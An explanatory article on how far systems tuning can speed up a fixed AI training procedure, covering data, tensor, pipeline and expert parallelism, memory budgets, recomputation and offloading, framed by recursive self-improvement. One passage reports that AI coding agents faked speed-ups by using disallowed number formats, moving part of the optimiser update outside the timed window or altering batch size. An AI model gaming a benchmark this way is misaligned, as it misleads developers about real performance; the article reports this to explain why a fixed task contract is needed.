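# How far systems tuning can speed up a fixed AI training procedure, and whether it can drive recursive self-improvement

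## What does it mean to speed up a fixed training procedure?

Training an AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and training one takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. That time depends partly on the size of the model, the amount of text and the learning algorithm, and partly on how well the developers divide the arithmetic among the chips and how much time the chips spend idle. Systems tuning tries to improve only the division of arithmetic and the idle time. Engineers change where each piece of the model is stored, how the chips exchange results and which low-level programs do the arithmetic, and they expect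 to get the same model sooner.

AI systems now do some of this work, so it is relevant to the debate over recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's improvements to AI development help produce the next improvements. Progress speeds up if each round makes the next one larger or quicker, and gradually stops if each round yields less than the one before. Whether systems tuning could drive this process depends on how much it can speed up a training run whose content does not change, and on whether the gain from one round carries over into the next.

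### One training step

A training run repeats the same step many times. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) describes a schedule of 1.2 million steps for Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released language model with 405 billion parameters.

The step begins with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of weights, and the pass ends by computing a loss, a number that measures how poorly the model predicted the tokens. A backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Finally, the optimiser update moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Llama's optimiser, AdamW, sets the size of each move using two running averages it stores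 for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the gradient squared. These averages are called the optimiser state. The next step needs the new weights, so it cannot start until the update has finished.

Nearly all the work in a step is matrix multiplication, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes twice as many. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) explains that each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two of the same size in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs. The total is 6 FLOP per weight per token, so a run needs about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic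 AI* (2026) adds a term for attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a passage to one another. At Llama's dimensions (126 layers, a width of 16,384, passages of 8,192 tokens), that term would raise the count by about 8 per cent, and many authors leave it out.

### Devices and the links between them

A device is one accelerator chip, usually a GPU or one of Google's TPUs, with its own attached memory. Weights and inputs have to travel from that memory to the chip's arithmetic units before the chip can multiply them. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on Nvidia H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers and move about 3.35 terabytes a second between its memory and its arithmetic units, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

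Data move more slowly between devices. In Meta's cluster, each server holds eight GPUs connected by NVLink, Nvidia's fast short-range link. GPUs in different servers connect at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, about one sixty-seventh of the speed of the H100's own memory. The network has three tiers, with 16 GPUs in a rack, 3,072 in a pod, and eight pods in a building. The links between pods have only a seventh of the capacity needed for every GPU to send at full speed. Latency, the delay before even a very short message arrives, can reach tens of microseconds in a cluster this size.

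### Data parallelism and the all-reduce

The simplest way to use many devices is data parallelism, in which every device holds a full copy of the model and receives a different share of the batch. Each device runs the forward and backward passes on its share and computes a partial gradient. The devices then add the partial gradients to get the gradient for the whole batch, and every copy makes the same update, so the copies stay identical. Apart from rounding, the arithmetic is the same as if one device had processed the whole batch.

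A copy can also span several devices, and it must when the model is too large for one. The Llama Team ran 128 copies of the model on 16,384 GPUs, with each copy spread over 128 GPUs. Each copy processed 16 passages of 8,192 tokens per step, so the whole batch was about 16.8 million tokens.

An all-reduce sums the gradients and gives every device the result. Suppose four devices each hold a partial gradient of the same length. In the first half, called a reduce-scatter, each device receives three quarter-length messages and ends up with the sum for one quarter of the gradient. In the second half, called an all-gather, each device receives the three summed quarters it lacks. Each device therefore receives six quarters in total, or 1.5 numbers for each number in the gradient. With N devices the figure is 2(N − 1)/N, which approaches 2 as N grows.

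Better programming cannot lower that figure, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive as a minimum. N − 1 messages have to arrive before any device can hold a complete sum, and the other N − 1 devices then need at least one message each. The one exception they note is a network whose switches do the adding, which can roughly halve the data the GPUs must receive.

Janapa Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, a framework for estimating the performance of machine-learning hardware, turns the count into a time:

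time = 2 × (N − 1)/N × M/B + 2 × (N − 1) × α

Here M is the size of the gradient in bytes, B is the bandwidth of a link, and α is the latency. As N grows, the bandwidth term approaches 2M/B, while the latency term keeps rising.

Suppose a model with 3 billion parameters and 2 bytes per gradient value (6 gigabytes in all) is trained with Llama's batch of 16.8 million tokens, over links that carry 50 gigabytes a second with a latency of 10 microseconds. On 128 H100s at full speed, the arithmetic of one step takes about 2.4 seconds and the all-reduce takes 0.24 seconds. With the same batch on 2,048 H100s, each device handles a sixteenth as many tokens, so the arithmetic falls to 0.15 seconds. The all-reduce rises slightly, to 0.28 seconds, and now takes longer than the arithmetic.

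### What has to stay the same

A claimed training speed-up is hard to interpret without knowing what was held fixed. In *Command Once, and Self-Evolve* (2026), the InfraRSI Team reports speed-ups of up to 2.75 times from an AI agent it built to tune training code. To prevent the agent from gaining speed by changing the task, the team set a "fixed task contract" that holds five things constant: the model architecture, the dataset, the number of tokens per optimiser update, the protocol for making those updates, and the set of permitted number formats. A run under these terms is a fixed training procedure, and systems tuning is any change that makes the run faster without altering the terms.

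(The letters RSI in the agent's name stand for recursive self-improvement in a narrow sense. The agent corrects its own predictions as a search goes on and reuses on one cluster what worked on another. Nothing in the loop retrains the language model that proposes the changes.)

Settings in a fixed training procedure can change during the run. The Llama Team began with batches of 4 million tokens, doubled them after 252 million tokens of training and doubled them again after 2.87 trillion. A contract for that run would fix this schedule of batch sizes.

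The team needed the contract because coding agents kept finding speed-ups that were not real. Some candidates used lower-precision numbers than the menu allowed. Others delayed part of an optimiser update until after the timed window, so the measured time left out some of the work. Changing the effective batch size could also improve the measured speed.

Two runs of the same training procedure can differ slightly because floating-point addition rounds its results, so adding the same gradients in a different order gives a slightly different sum. Requiring identical output to the last bit would therefore rule out most changes of layout. The InfraRSI Team compare losses instead. By default, they accept a candidate if its average loss over a short test window is within 3 per cent of the original's. This test catches large errors, but it is loose for a finished model, since developers often use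 large amounts of extra computation to lower the loss by a few per cent. A short window can also miss an error that builds up slowly. When the Llama Team compared training losses across different ways of dividing the model, they found several numerical problems that they had to fix, and they chose to accumulate gradients in 32-bit numbers for stability.

The boundary between tuning a training procedure and changing it is disputable, and three cases cause most of the difficulty. Smaller number formats let a chip do more operations per second but round more coarsely, so switching to one counts as tuning only if the rules allowed that format beforehand. Larger batches keep devices busier, but they change how often the model updates and how much data each update uses. Asynchronous updates let devices continue without waiting for one another's gradients, but some gradients are then computed from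 out-of-date weights. The boundary is useful because it separates gains that come from using the hardware better from those that come at least partly from changing what the hardware computes. A developer who cares only about the quality of the final model could still fairly call it arbitrary.

### How long a run takes

Four quantities fix the length of a run:

time = C / (N × P × U)

| Term | Meaning | Llama 3.1 405B | What changes it |
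|---|---|---|---|
| C | arithmetic that the training requires | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | a different model, dataset or algorithm |
| N | number of devices | 16,384 | buying or renting more |
| P | peak speed of one device | 989 × 10¹² FLOP a second | newer chips, smaller number formats |
| U | share of peak speed that does required work | 0.40 | systems tuning |

C follows from the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token: 6 × 405 billion weights × 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Meta also reports. The formula gives 68 days at U = 0.40 and 34 days at U = 0.80. The Llama Team measured U between 38 and 43 per cent, so 0.40 is a reasonable value for their run. The run took longer than the formula predicts because it used "up to" 16,384 GPUs, not always all of them, and lost time to faults and maintenance. Useful training filled a little over 90 per cent of the elapsed time, which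 by itself could stretch 68 days to about 75.

U is usually called model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) defines it as observed throughput divided by the throughput the same hardware would reach at peak speed, with no time lost to memory or communication. MFU counts only the arithmetic that the model requires. Engineers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them in the backward pass, and MFU excludes this repeated work even though it keeps the chip busy. MFU also differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that GPU utilisation can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip that spends its time moving data still registers as busy.

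Reported MFU values need care because both the numerator and the denominator can be calculated in different ways. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives 21 per cent for a run on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, leaves attention out of the numerator, which lowers it by about 2 per cent in that model. The choice of denominator can introduce a much larger error. Nvidia's specification sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP a second, a speed it reaches only when half the entries in a matrix are zeros in a set pattern. The peak for ordinary training is half that, so dividing by the listed number halves the apparent utilisation.

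U cannot exceed 1, provided the devices actually execute the operations that C counts, so systems tuning can make a run at 0.40 at most 2.5 times faster. The practical limit is lower, because How To Scale Your Model puts the H100 at around 80 to 85 per cent of its claimed peak in normal use, which would limit the speedup to a little over a factor of two. Hardware specifications set no such limit on reductions in C. If researchers find an algorithm that reaches the same quality with a tenth of the arithmetic, the run takes a tenth of the time at the same utilisation, and the formula doesn't rule out further reductions. But such an algorithm changes the training procedure, so it falls outside the contract.

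### What keeps utilisation below 1

A device reaches its peak speed only if data arrive fast enough to feed it. Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline* (2009), put the limit in one line:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte moved)

A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP it performs per byte moved. As arithmetic intensity increases, attainable speed rises in a straight line and then levels off, so the graph is called a roofline. For the H100, it levels off at about 295 FLOP per byte (989 trillion FLOP per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second). Programs below that figure are bandwidth-bound, and those above it are compute-bound.

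When a layer multiplies a batch of tokens by a large matrix of 16-bit weights, it fetches 2 bytes per weight and does 2 FLOP with that weight for every token, so its arithmetic intensity is roughly the number of tokens. With 100 tokens, an H100 can do at most 100 FLOP per byte × 3.35 trillion bytes a second = 335 trillion FLOP a second, a third of its peak. With 1,000 tokens, the layer is compute-bound, so faster memory would not speed it up. Some operations stay memory-bound at any size. For example, multiplying two lists of numbers term by term and summing the products takes about half an operation per byte, however long the lists are.

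The same reasoning applies to the links between devices, where the threshold is far higher. On a link of 50 gigabytes a second, an H100 must perform about 20,000 FLOP for each byte it receives to keep communication from taking longer than arithmetic. The hypothetical 3-billion-parameter model performs about 198,000 FLOP per byte on 128 devices but only about 12,000 on 2,048, so its all-reduce takes longer than its arithmetic at the larger scale.

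Devices can often compute and communicate at the same time. A training step takes the sum of the computation and communication times if the two don't overlap, but only the longer of those times if they overlap perfectly. The sum is at most twice the longer time, so overlapping communication with computation can at best double the speed of a step.

The speed-up from tuning depends heavily on how well optimised the program already is. Williams and colleagues drew a series of lower ceilings under the roof, one for each optimisation a program might lack. On their 2008-era AMD processor, which had a peak of 17.6 billion FLOP a second, a program without two standard arithmetic optimisations could reach only 2.2 billion. Adding those optimisations can make such a program up to eight times faster, while tuning a program already near the roof gains almost nothing. A large reported speed-up may therefore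 reflect a poor starting point as much as the skill of the person or system that did the tuning.

Amdahl's law limits how much a job can gain from speeding up one of its parts. It was originally about parallel computers, whose gain depends on how much of a program has to run serially, but it applies to any job made of parts. If one part takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. Suppose the devices in a training step spend 30 per cent of the time waiting for communication. Doubling the speed of that communication makes the step 1.18 times faster. Doubling it again brings the total to 1.29, and a third doubling brings it to 1.36. If communication took no time at all, the step would be 1.43 times faster than at the start, and any further gain would have to come from the other 70 per cent. The InfraRSI Team build this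 limit into their agent, which caps the predicted gain from any single change at the maximum that the affected part's share of the step allows.

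## How does device memory limit training?

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a large model's weights are only a small part of what training has to store there. When memory runs out, developers can free some in several ways, but each adds arithmetic or communication. Memory therefore limits how fast a fixed training procedure can run, as well as how large the model can be.

### The memory budget

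Most large models train in mixed precision. The forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers, which the chips process fastest, while the optimiser works in 32 bits. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, count the bytes that each weight needs under the optimiser Adam, which stores the same two running averages as Llama's AdamW:

| Stored for each weight | Bytes | Llama 3.1 405B |
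|---|---|---|
| working copy of the weight, 16-bit | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| master copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| running average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| running average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| total | 16 | 6.48 TB |

The master copy is needed because a single update is usually tiny compared with the weight it changes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a change smaller than about one part in 500 is lost to rounding, so a weight stored only in that format could receive thousands of small updates without changing.

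At 16 bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B fills the memory of 81 H100s before they process any tokens. The number of bytes per weight depends on the training recipe. In *ZeRO-Infinity*, Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021) count 20 because they also keep a 32-bit gradient, which would raise the total to 8.1 terabytes, or 102 H100s.

A model's memory needs can grow faster than its arithmetic. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, but training must store the weights, gradients and optimiser state of every expert. Nvidia's report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. At 16 bytes per weight, training it takes about 11 terabytes of memory, but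 only roughly as much arithmetic per token as a model one-eighteenth its size.

### Activations and recomputation

During the forward pass, a device stores results, called activations, that the backward pass reuses. For example, computing the gradient of a weight matrix requires the input that matrix received. Activations take up memory in addition to the 16 bytes per weight, and their size depends on how much text the device processes at once.

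*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) adds up the memory that activations take in one layer of a GPT-style model. Suppose a device processes *b* passages of *s* tokens together, the layer has width *h*, and its attention operation has *a* heads, which compare the tokens with one another in parallel. Storing one 16-bit number for each token and each unit of width takes 2*sbh* bytes.

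| Part of the layer | What it stores | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| attention, per token | shared input (2sbh), queries, keys and values (6sbh), input to the output matrix (2sbh), dropout mask (sbh) | 11sbh |
| attention, per pair of tokens | scores (2as²b), dropout mask (as²b), scores after dropout (2as²b) | 5as²b |
| feed-forward network | inputs to its two matrices (2sbh and 8sbh), input to the non-linear function between them (8sbh), dropout mask (sbh) | 19sbh |
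| two normalisation steps | their inputs | 4sbh |

(Dropout sets random values to zero during training, and the mask records which ones, at one byte each.) The total is

activation bytes per layer = sbh × (34 + 5as/h)

GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, has 96 layers, 96 heads and a width of 12,288, and it trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, or about three pages of text. The term 5as/h comes to 80, so one passage needs 2.9 gigabytes per layer and 275 gigabytes for the whole model, which is more than three H100s can hold.

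The standard remedy is to store only the input to each layer and run the layer forward again when the backward pass reaches it. Storage falls to 2sbh bytes per layer, or 4.8 gigabytes across all of GPT-3's layers. This full recomputation adds roughly one forward pass to each step. A backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so the work per step rises from three units to four, an increase of a third. When Korthikanti and colleagues timed one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, full recomputation raised the time from 19.6 to 27.2 milliseconds, or 39 per cent. The increase was more than a third because they had already shortened the ordinary backward pass by overlapping it with communication. MFU leaves out repeated arithmetic, so full recomputation limits it to about 0.75 even on a device that never waits for data.

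Much of this repeated work is avoidable. The scores for pairs of tokens take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to produce. Recomputing only those scores saves 70 per cent of GPT-3's activation memory for 2.7 per cent more FLOP, and 65 per cent of a 530-billion-parameter model's for 1.6 per cent more. Korthikanti and colleagues combined this selective recomputation with splitting across devices some activations that tensor parallelism leaves duplicated. Together, the two changes raised throughput by 29 to 32 per cent over full recomputation on four models of 22 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A training step of the 530-billion-parameter model took 37.8 seconds instead of 49.1.

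This kind of gain is available only once. The two changes removed over 90 per cent of the time that recomputation had added, so later tuning can recover little more from the same source. Many training programs also already have part of the gain. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *OOM* that FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, avoids storing the full set of pairwise scores.

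Activations remain large after all this. At Llama's dimensions, the layer inputs alone take 34 gigabytes for one passage of 8,192 tokens.

### Storing each number once

Ordinary data parallelism wastes memory, because every device stores the same 16 bytes for every weight. ZeRO, short for Zero Redundancy Optimizer, removes the duplicates in three stages. With W weights on N devices, they compare as follows:

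| | Divided among devices | Bytes per device | Llama 3.1 405B, 128 devices | Numbers received per weight, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| data parallelism | nothing | 16W | 6,480 GB | 2 |
| stage 1 | optimiser state and master weights | 4W + 12W/N | 1,658 GB | 2 |
| stage 2 | gradients as well | 2W + 14W/N | 854 GB | 2 |
| stage 3 | working weights as well | 16W/N | 51 GB | 3 |

Stages 1 and 2 of ZeRO add no communication because the weight update happens between the two halves of the all-reduce, the reduce-scatter and the all-gather. After the reduce-scatter, each device updates only the slice of the weights whose gradient it has just summed, so it needs optimiser state only for that slice. The all-gather then distributes the new weights instead of the summed gradients, and the volume of data is the same.

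In stage 3, each device stores only part of the working weights, so it has to collect the rest for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. Together with the reduce-scatter of the gradients, this comes to three numbers per weight, or 1.5 times the original communication. But memory per device keeps falling as devices are added, and Llama 3.1 405B fits on 128 H100s only with stage 3.

PyTorch, the most common programming library for this work, offers stage 3 as Fully Sharded Data Parallel, or FSDP. *PyTorch FSDP* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes how it groups a model's layers into units. Each device gathers the missing slices of a unit's weights before running the unit and discards them afterwards. The backward pass gathers them again, then sums the gradients and leaves each device with its slice. A device therefore needs room for its share of the model plus the largest single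 unit. FSDP can gather the next unit while the current one computes, which hides some of the communication but requires memory for both. Developers can also divide the model within smaller groups of devices and keep one full copy per group, which uses more memory but shortens the distances data travel.

The current version is FSDP2. PyTorch has deprecated the original as of release 2.11, according to the Ohio Supercomputer Center's *HOWTO* guide. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* that FSDP2 still spends time rearranging data between the layouts used for communication and by the model. When they trained Llama 3.1 70B with about 8,000 tokens per GPU, this copying took 6.4 per cent of each step and briefly kept two copies of the same weights in memory. Their replacement shortened steps by up to 27 per cent on 64 GPUs, but by at most 6 per cent compared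 with a faster communication path that PyTorch already offers.

### How a shortage of memory costs time

Stage 3 leaves 51 gigabytes of Llama's training state on each of 128 H100s, and the layer inputs for one passage take another 34. That makes 85 gigabytes, so the run does not fit even with full recomputation. On 256 H100s, the state falls to 25 gigabytes per device. The layer inputs still take 34, a gathered layer and its gradients take about 13, and the recomputed activations of one layer take about 5, for a total of about 77. The run fits, but there is no room to gather the next layer early, so the devices would wait for every gather to finish.

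Memory also determines how often a device must gather the model. The Llama batch contains 2,048 passages, or eight for each of 256 devices. A device with room for only one passage at a time has to process its eight in turn, as separate micro-batches, and gather the whole model twice for each. Stage 3 moves three 2-byte numbers per weight for each micro-batch, and the model needs 6 FLOP per weight per token, so the FLOP per byte received equals the number of tokens in the micro-batch. Processing eight passages together would give 65,536 FLOP per byte, but processing one gives only 8,192, which is below the roughly 20,000 that an H100 needs to avoid waiting for data on a link of 50 gigabytes a second.

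Good communication software can lower that threshold by up to a factor of eight, to about 2,500 FLOP per byte, by having each server fetch each weight over the slow network once and pass it among its eight GPUs over NVLink. A single passage is then enough. The threshold is harder to reach with a mixture-of-experts model, because the GPUs gather all the experts but use only a few for each token. With DeepSeek-V3's proportions, 8,192 tokens give only about 440 FLOP per byte.

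Measurements by Wang and colleagues fit this account. Their software saved a little over half a second per step on Llama 3.1 70B at both 16,000 and 32,000 tokens per GPU. Steps took roughly twice as long at 32,000 tokens, so the saving fell from 6.1 to 3.1 per cent. A developer with enough memory for larger micro-batches therefore has proportionally less to gain from reducing communication overhead.

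Adding devices reduces how much each one must store, but it also makes gathering slower. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with FSDP, giving each H100 two passages of 4,096 tokens. Beyond 128 GPUs, communication took too long to overlap fully with computation, and throughput per GPU fell by 37 per cent between 128 and 2,048 GPUs. *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes a PyTorch training system, puts the limit of FSDP alone higher, at around 512 GPUs. The limit depends on the network and on how many tokens each device processes between gathers. Both papers recommend combining FSDP with tensor or pipeline parallelism at larger scales.

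In practice a developer cannot fill all 80 gigabytes either. Training allocates and releases blocks of different sizes, so the free space breaks into pieces too small to use. The ZeRO team saw extreme cases in which runs ran out of usable memory with over 30 per cent still free. Zhao and colleagues warn that a run close to the limit is also more likely to stop and reorganise its memory, which can slow training considerably.

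### Offloading to host memory and disk

Every server also has ordinary memory attached to its central processors, called host memory, and usually fast disks. Both hold far more than the GPUs do. On the servers in *ZeRO-Infinity*, 16 Nvidia V100s had a total of 0.5 terabytes of memory, compared with 1.5 terabytes of host memory and 28 terabytes of disk. But the connection from the GPUs to host memory and disk was slow. A V100 could read its own memory at 600 to 900 gigabytes a second, but when all 16 read at once, each got only 3 gigabytes a second from host memory and 1.6 from disk.

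Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate the cost with one formula, which assumes that transfers and arithmetic do not overlap:

efficiency = (I × B) / (I × B + P)

I is the FLOP performed per byte moved, B is the bandwidth of the connection, and P is the arithmetic speed the device reaches when it never waits for data. For a V100 with a P of 70 trillion FLOP a second, processing one passage of 1,024 tokens at 50 per cent efficiency required a bandwidth of about 70 gigabytes a second for weights and gradients. Optimiser state required nearly four times as much. Layer inputs required less than 2 gigabytes a second, because a wide layer does a lot of arithmetic for each input it stores.

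Offloading layer inputs therefore takes little bandwidth, while offloading optimiser state takes a lot. Leaving the optimiser state in host memory and having the central processors perform the update there reduces the traffic, because only gradients and new weights cross the connection. A larger batch also helps, since it provides more arithmetic for the same transfer, but a fixed training procedure fixes the batch size. Faster chips make the problem worse unless the connection's bandwidth also increases. At its peak, an H100 performs 14 times as much arithmetic per second as one of those V100s, so it would need 14 times the bandwidth for the same efficiency.

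Offloading lets developers train models that would otherwise not fit. *SuperOffload* (2025) reports training a 25-billion-parameter model on a single GH200, an Nvidia product that pairs a GPU with a central processor. The model was seven times the size of the largest that GPU-only methods could train. Larger models also exhaust host memory, which is typically only twice the size of a server's total GPU memory, according to *MLP-Offload* (2025). Their optimiser state then spills over to disk, where bandwidth is orders of magnitude lower. The MLP-Offload software made training steps 2.5 times faster than the offloading system it extends, partly by using several storage paths at once. *HyperOffload* (2026) describes software that moves optimiser state off the device after each update and back before the next, but may leave it in place when the updates are too short to justify the transfer.

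The best use of scarce GPU memory depends on the batch size, as Yang and colleagues found when training Qwen3.6-35B, a mixture-of-experts model, on four H100s. With a batch of 32 passages, a step took 8.48 seconds when their system streamed every expert from host memory, and 5.02 seconds when it kept the experts' training state for 23 layers on the GPUs. At 128 passages, the best plan kept that state for only one layer, because activations took up more of the memory. Across a range of batch sizes, the system's throughput averaged 1.58 times that of FSDP2 with offloading on H100s, and 4.08 times on consumer GPUs with 24 gigabytes each. These gains come from managing a shortage of GPU memory. A run with enough of it doesn't need these transfers from host memory, so it would gain nothing from tuning them.

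### What larger memories would change

In 2021 Rajbhandari and colleagues observed that the largest models had grown a thousandfold in three years, while the memory of a single GPU had grown only fivefold, from 16 to 80 gigabytes. Accelerators have since gained more memory. If each device had 288 gigabytes, 3.6 times the capacity of an H100, the training state of Llama 3.1 405B would fit on 23 devices instead of 81. With 256 such devices and full recomputation, each could process four passages at a time instead of one and still have about 95 gigabytes to spare, enough to gather layers early. Each device would then perform 32,768 FLOP per byte received, up from 8,192.

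For a GPT-style layer at Llama's dimensions, storing all activations except the pairwise attention results takes about 575 gigabytes per passage, so the device would still have to recompute much of the forward pass or share the activations with other devices.

The benefit also depends on what else changes in the new chip. If it did arithmetic four times as fast but had the same links, it would need four times as many FLOP per byte to stay busy, which would cancel the gain from the larger micro-batches. Fernandez and colleagues compared GPU generations and similarly concluded that faster arithmetic will improve training only marginally unless networks and memory capacity also improve.

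Extra memory stops helping once a device has no more text to put in it. A fixed training procedure sets the batch size, and Llama's batch of 2,048 passages is enough to give 2,048 devices one passage each. The Llama Team used up to 16,384 GPUs, or eight per passage, so they had to split the work on each passage among several GPUs, however much memory each GPU had.

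## What do tensor, expert and pipeline parallelism cost?

Developers can split the work on one passage among GPUs in several ways. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices of each layer among GPUs, while pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different group of layers. Mixture-of-experts models also allow expert parallelism, which places the experts on different GPUs. None of these methods changes the training procedure, but tensor and expert parallelism add communication, and pipeline parallelism leaves GPUs idle for part of every step.

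### Tensor parallelism

The feed-forward network in a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W₁, applies the non-linear function GeLU to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a matrix W₂. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) showed how devices can share this work while exchanging data only once in the forward pass.

To share the network between two devices, Shoeybi and colleagues split W₁ by columns and W₂ by rows. Each device gets complete values for half the columns of W₁ and can apply GeLU to them immediately. The results are the inputs that its half of W₂ needs. Each device then computes a partial sum of the output, and an all-reduce adds the two. If W₁ were split by rows instead, each device could compute only part of every sum, and the devices would have to add their parts before applying GeLU, because GeLU of a total differs from the total of separate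 GeLUs. (For partial sums of 3 and −2, GeLU of the total is 0.84, while the two separate GeLUs add up to 2.95.)

Attention splits in a similar way, with each device computing some of the heads and another all-reduce summing the partial results. A layer therefore needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. This communication is hard to overlap with computation because the next operation usually needs the finished sum.

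Its cost follows from a short calculation. A standard layer of width h has 12h² weights, so its forward pass takes 24h² FLOP per token, leaving out the comparison of tokens with one another. If t devices with peak speed P share the layer, then

computation time per token = 24h² / (t × P)

Each of the two all-reduces sums h numbers of 2 bytes for every token, and each device receives 2(t − 1)/t times that amount. If a device receives data at bandwidth B, then

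communication time per token = 8h(t − 1) / (t × B)

Dividing one by the other gives

computation time / communication time = 3hB / ((t − 1) × P)

Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, and NVLink carries 450 gigabytes a second in each direction between H100s. With eight GPUs in one server, the ratio of computation time to communication time in the forward pass is about 3.2. With eight GPUs in different servers, connected at 50 gigabytes a second, it is 0.36. The backward pass does twice the arithmetic for the same communication, which raises the ratios over a whole step to 4.8 and 0.53. If communication did not overlap with computation, it would take about 17 per cent of the layer's time inside a server and 65 per cent between servers.

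The number of tokens cancels out of this ratio, so larger micro-batches make sharded parallelism more efficient but not tensor parallelism, which needs wider layers, faster links or fewer devices. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, therefore recommend using tensor parallelism only up to the number of GPUs in a server, and pipeline parallelism beyond that. Splitting a layer more finely also leaves each GPU with smaller matrices, which it multiplies less efficiently. In their experiments, the worst combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism halved throughput, even with fast links between servers.

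Tensor parallelism can be too slow even inside a server. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the link's bandwidth as 160 gigabytes a second. With eight-way tensor parallelism, communication would take twice as long as computation in the forward pass of a standard layer of the model's width, 7,168. DeepSeek saved enough memory elsewhere to train the model without tensor parallelism.

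Newer systems extend the fast links to a whole rack. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs, each with 1.8 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, or 900 gigabytes in each direction. Outside the rack, each GPU gets 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second. Each GPU also computes faster, at about 2,500 trillion FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers. At Llama's width, eight-way tensor parallelism has a ratio of 2.5 on this hardware, slightly worse than on H100s. The ratio falls to 1.2 for 16-way parallelism and 0.25 when a layer is split across all 72 GPUs. The rack therefore makes 16-way tensor parallelism feasible, but 72-way would leave the GPUs idle most of the time.

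Dividing each matrix by both rows and columns can reduce the traffic at these higher degrees. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give a formula for this split. With 64 devices and a feed-forward network four times as wide as the layer, the best such split moves less than half as much data as splitting along the network's inner width alone.

### Expert parallelism

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router scores the experts for each token and picks the best few (eight in DeepSeek-V3). With expert parallelism, those experts are usually on other devices. Each device sends its tokens to the devices that hold the chosen experts, and those devices send back the results. Each of these exchanges is called an all-to-all, because every device may have data to send to every other. Every mixture-of-experts layer needs one all-to-all to dispatch the tokens and another to combine the results,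 plus two more in the backward pass.

According to *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (2026), developers generally prefer expert parallelism to tensor or pipeline parallelism for large mixture-of-experts models because it uses memory and bandwidth more efficiently. It keeps each expert's matrices whole, whereas tensor parallelism would split matrices that are already small.

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* gives the amount each device sends in one exchange as roughly

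T × K × h × (E − 1)/E numbers

where T is the number of tokens on the device, K the number of experts per token, h the width and E the number of devices sharing the experts. As E grows, the amount levels off, but more of it has to cross the slow links between servers.

The width of the experts determines whether their arithmetic takes longer than this exchange. An expert with inner width f typically has three matrices of h × f weights, so it performs 6hf FLOP per token. With 16-bit numbers, sending the token's data takes 2h bytes each way. That gives 1.5f FLOP per byte, however many experts each token uses. DeepSeek-V3's experts have an inner width of 2,048, so they perform about 3,100 FLOP per byte. On an H100, the arithmetic takes as long as the exchange at about 2,200 FLOP per byte over NVLink, and at about 20,000 over a 50-gigabyte-per-second link between servers. The experts' arithmetic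 is therefore long enough to cover the exchange inside a server but far too short to cover it between servers.

Attention and the other parts of the layer add arithmetic that can also overlap with the exchange. Even so, DeepSeek's engineers put the ratio of computation to communication at only about 1:1 in their run, which spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Nvidia's Megatron Core engineers estimate that without optimisation, the exchanges in a model like this can take up to 60 per cent of training time.

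DeepSeek reduced the communication overhead by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. It sent the token over the slow network only once per server, then passed it to the right GPUs over NVLink. It also overlapped communication with computation, which by its account completely hid the communication time. The overlap required reserving 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units, about 15 per cent, for communication.

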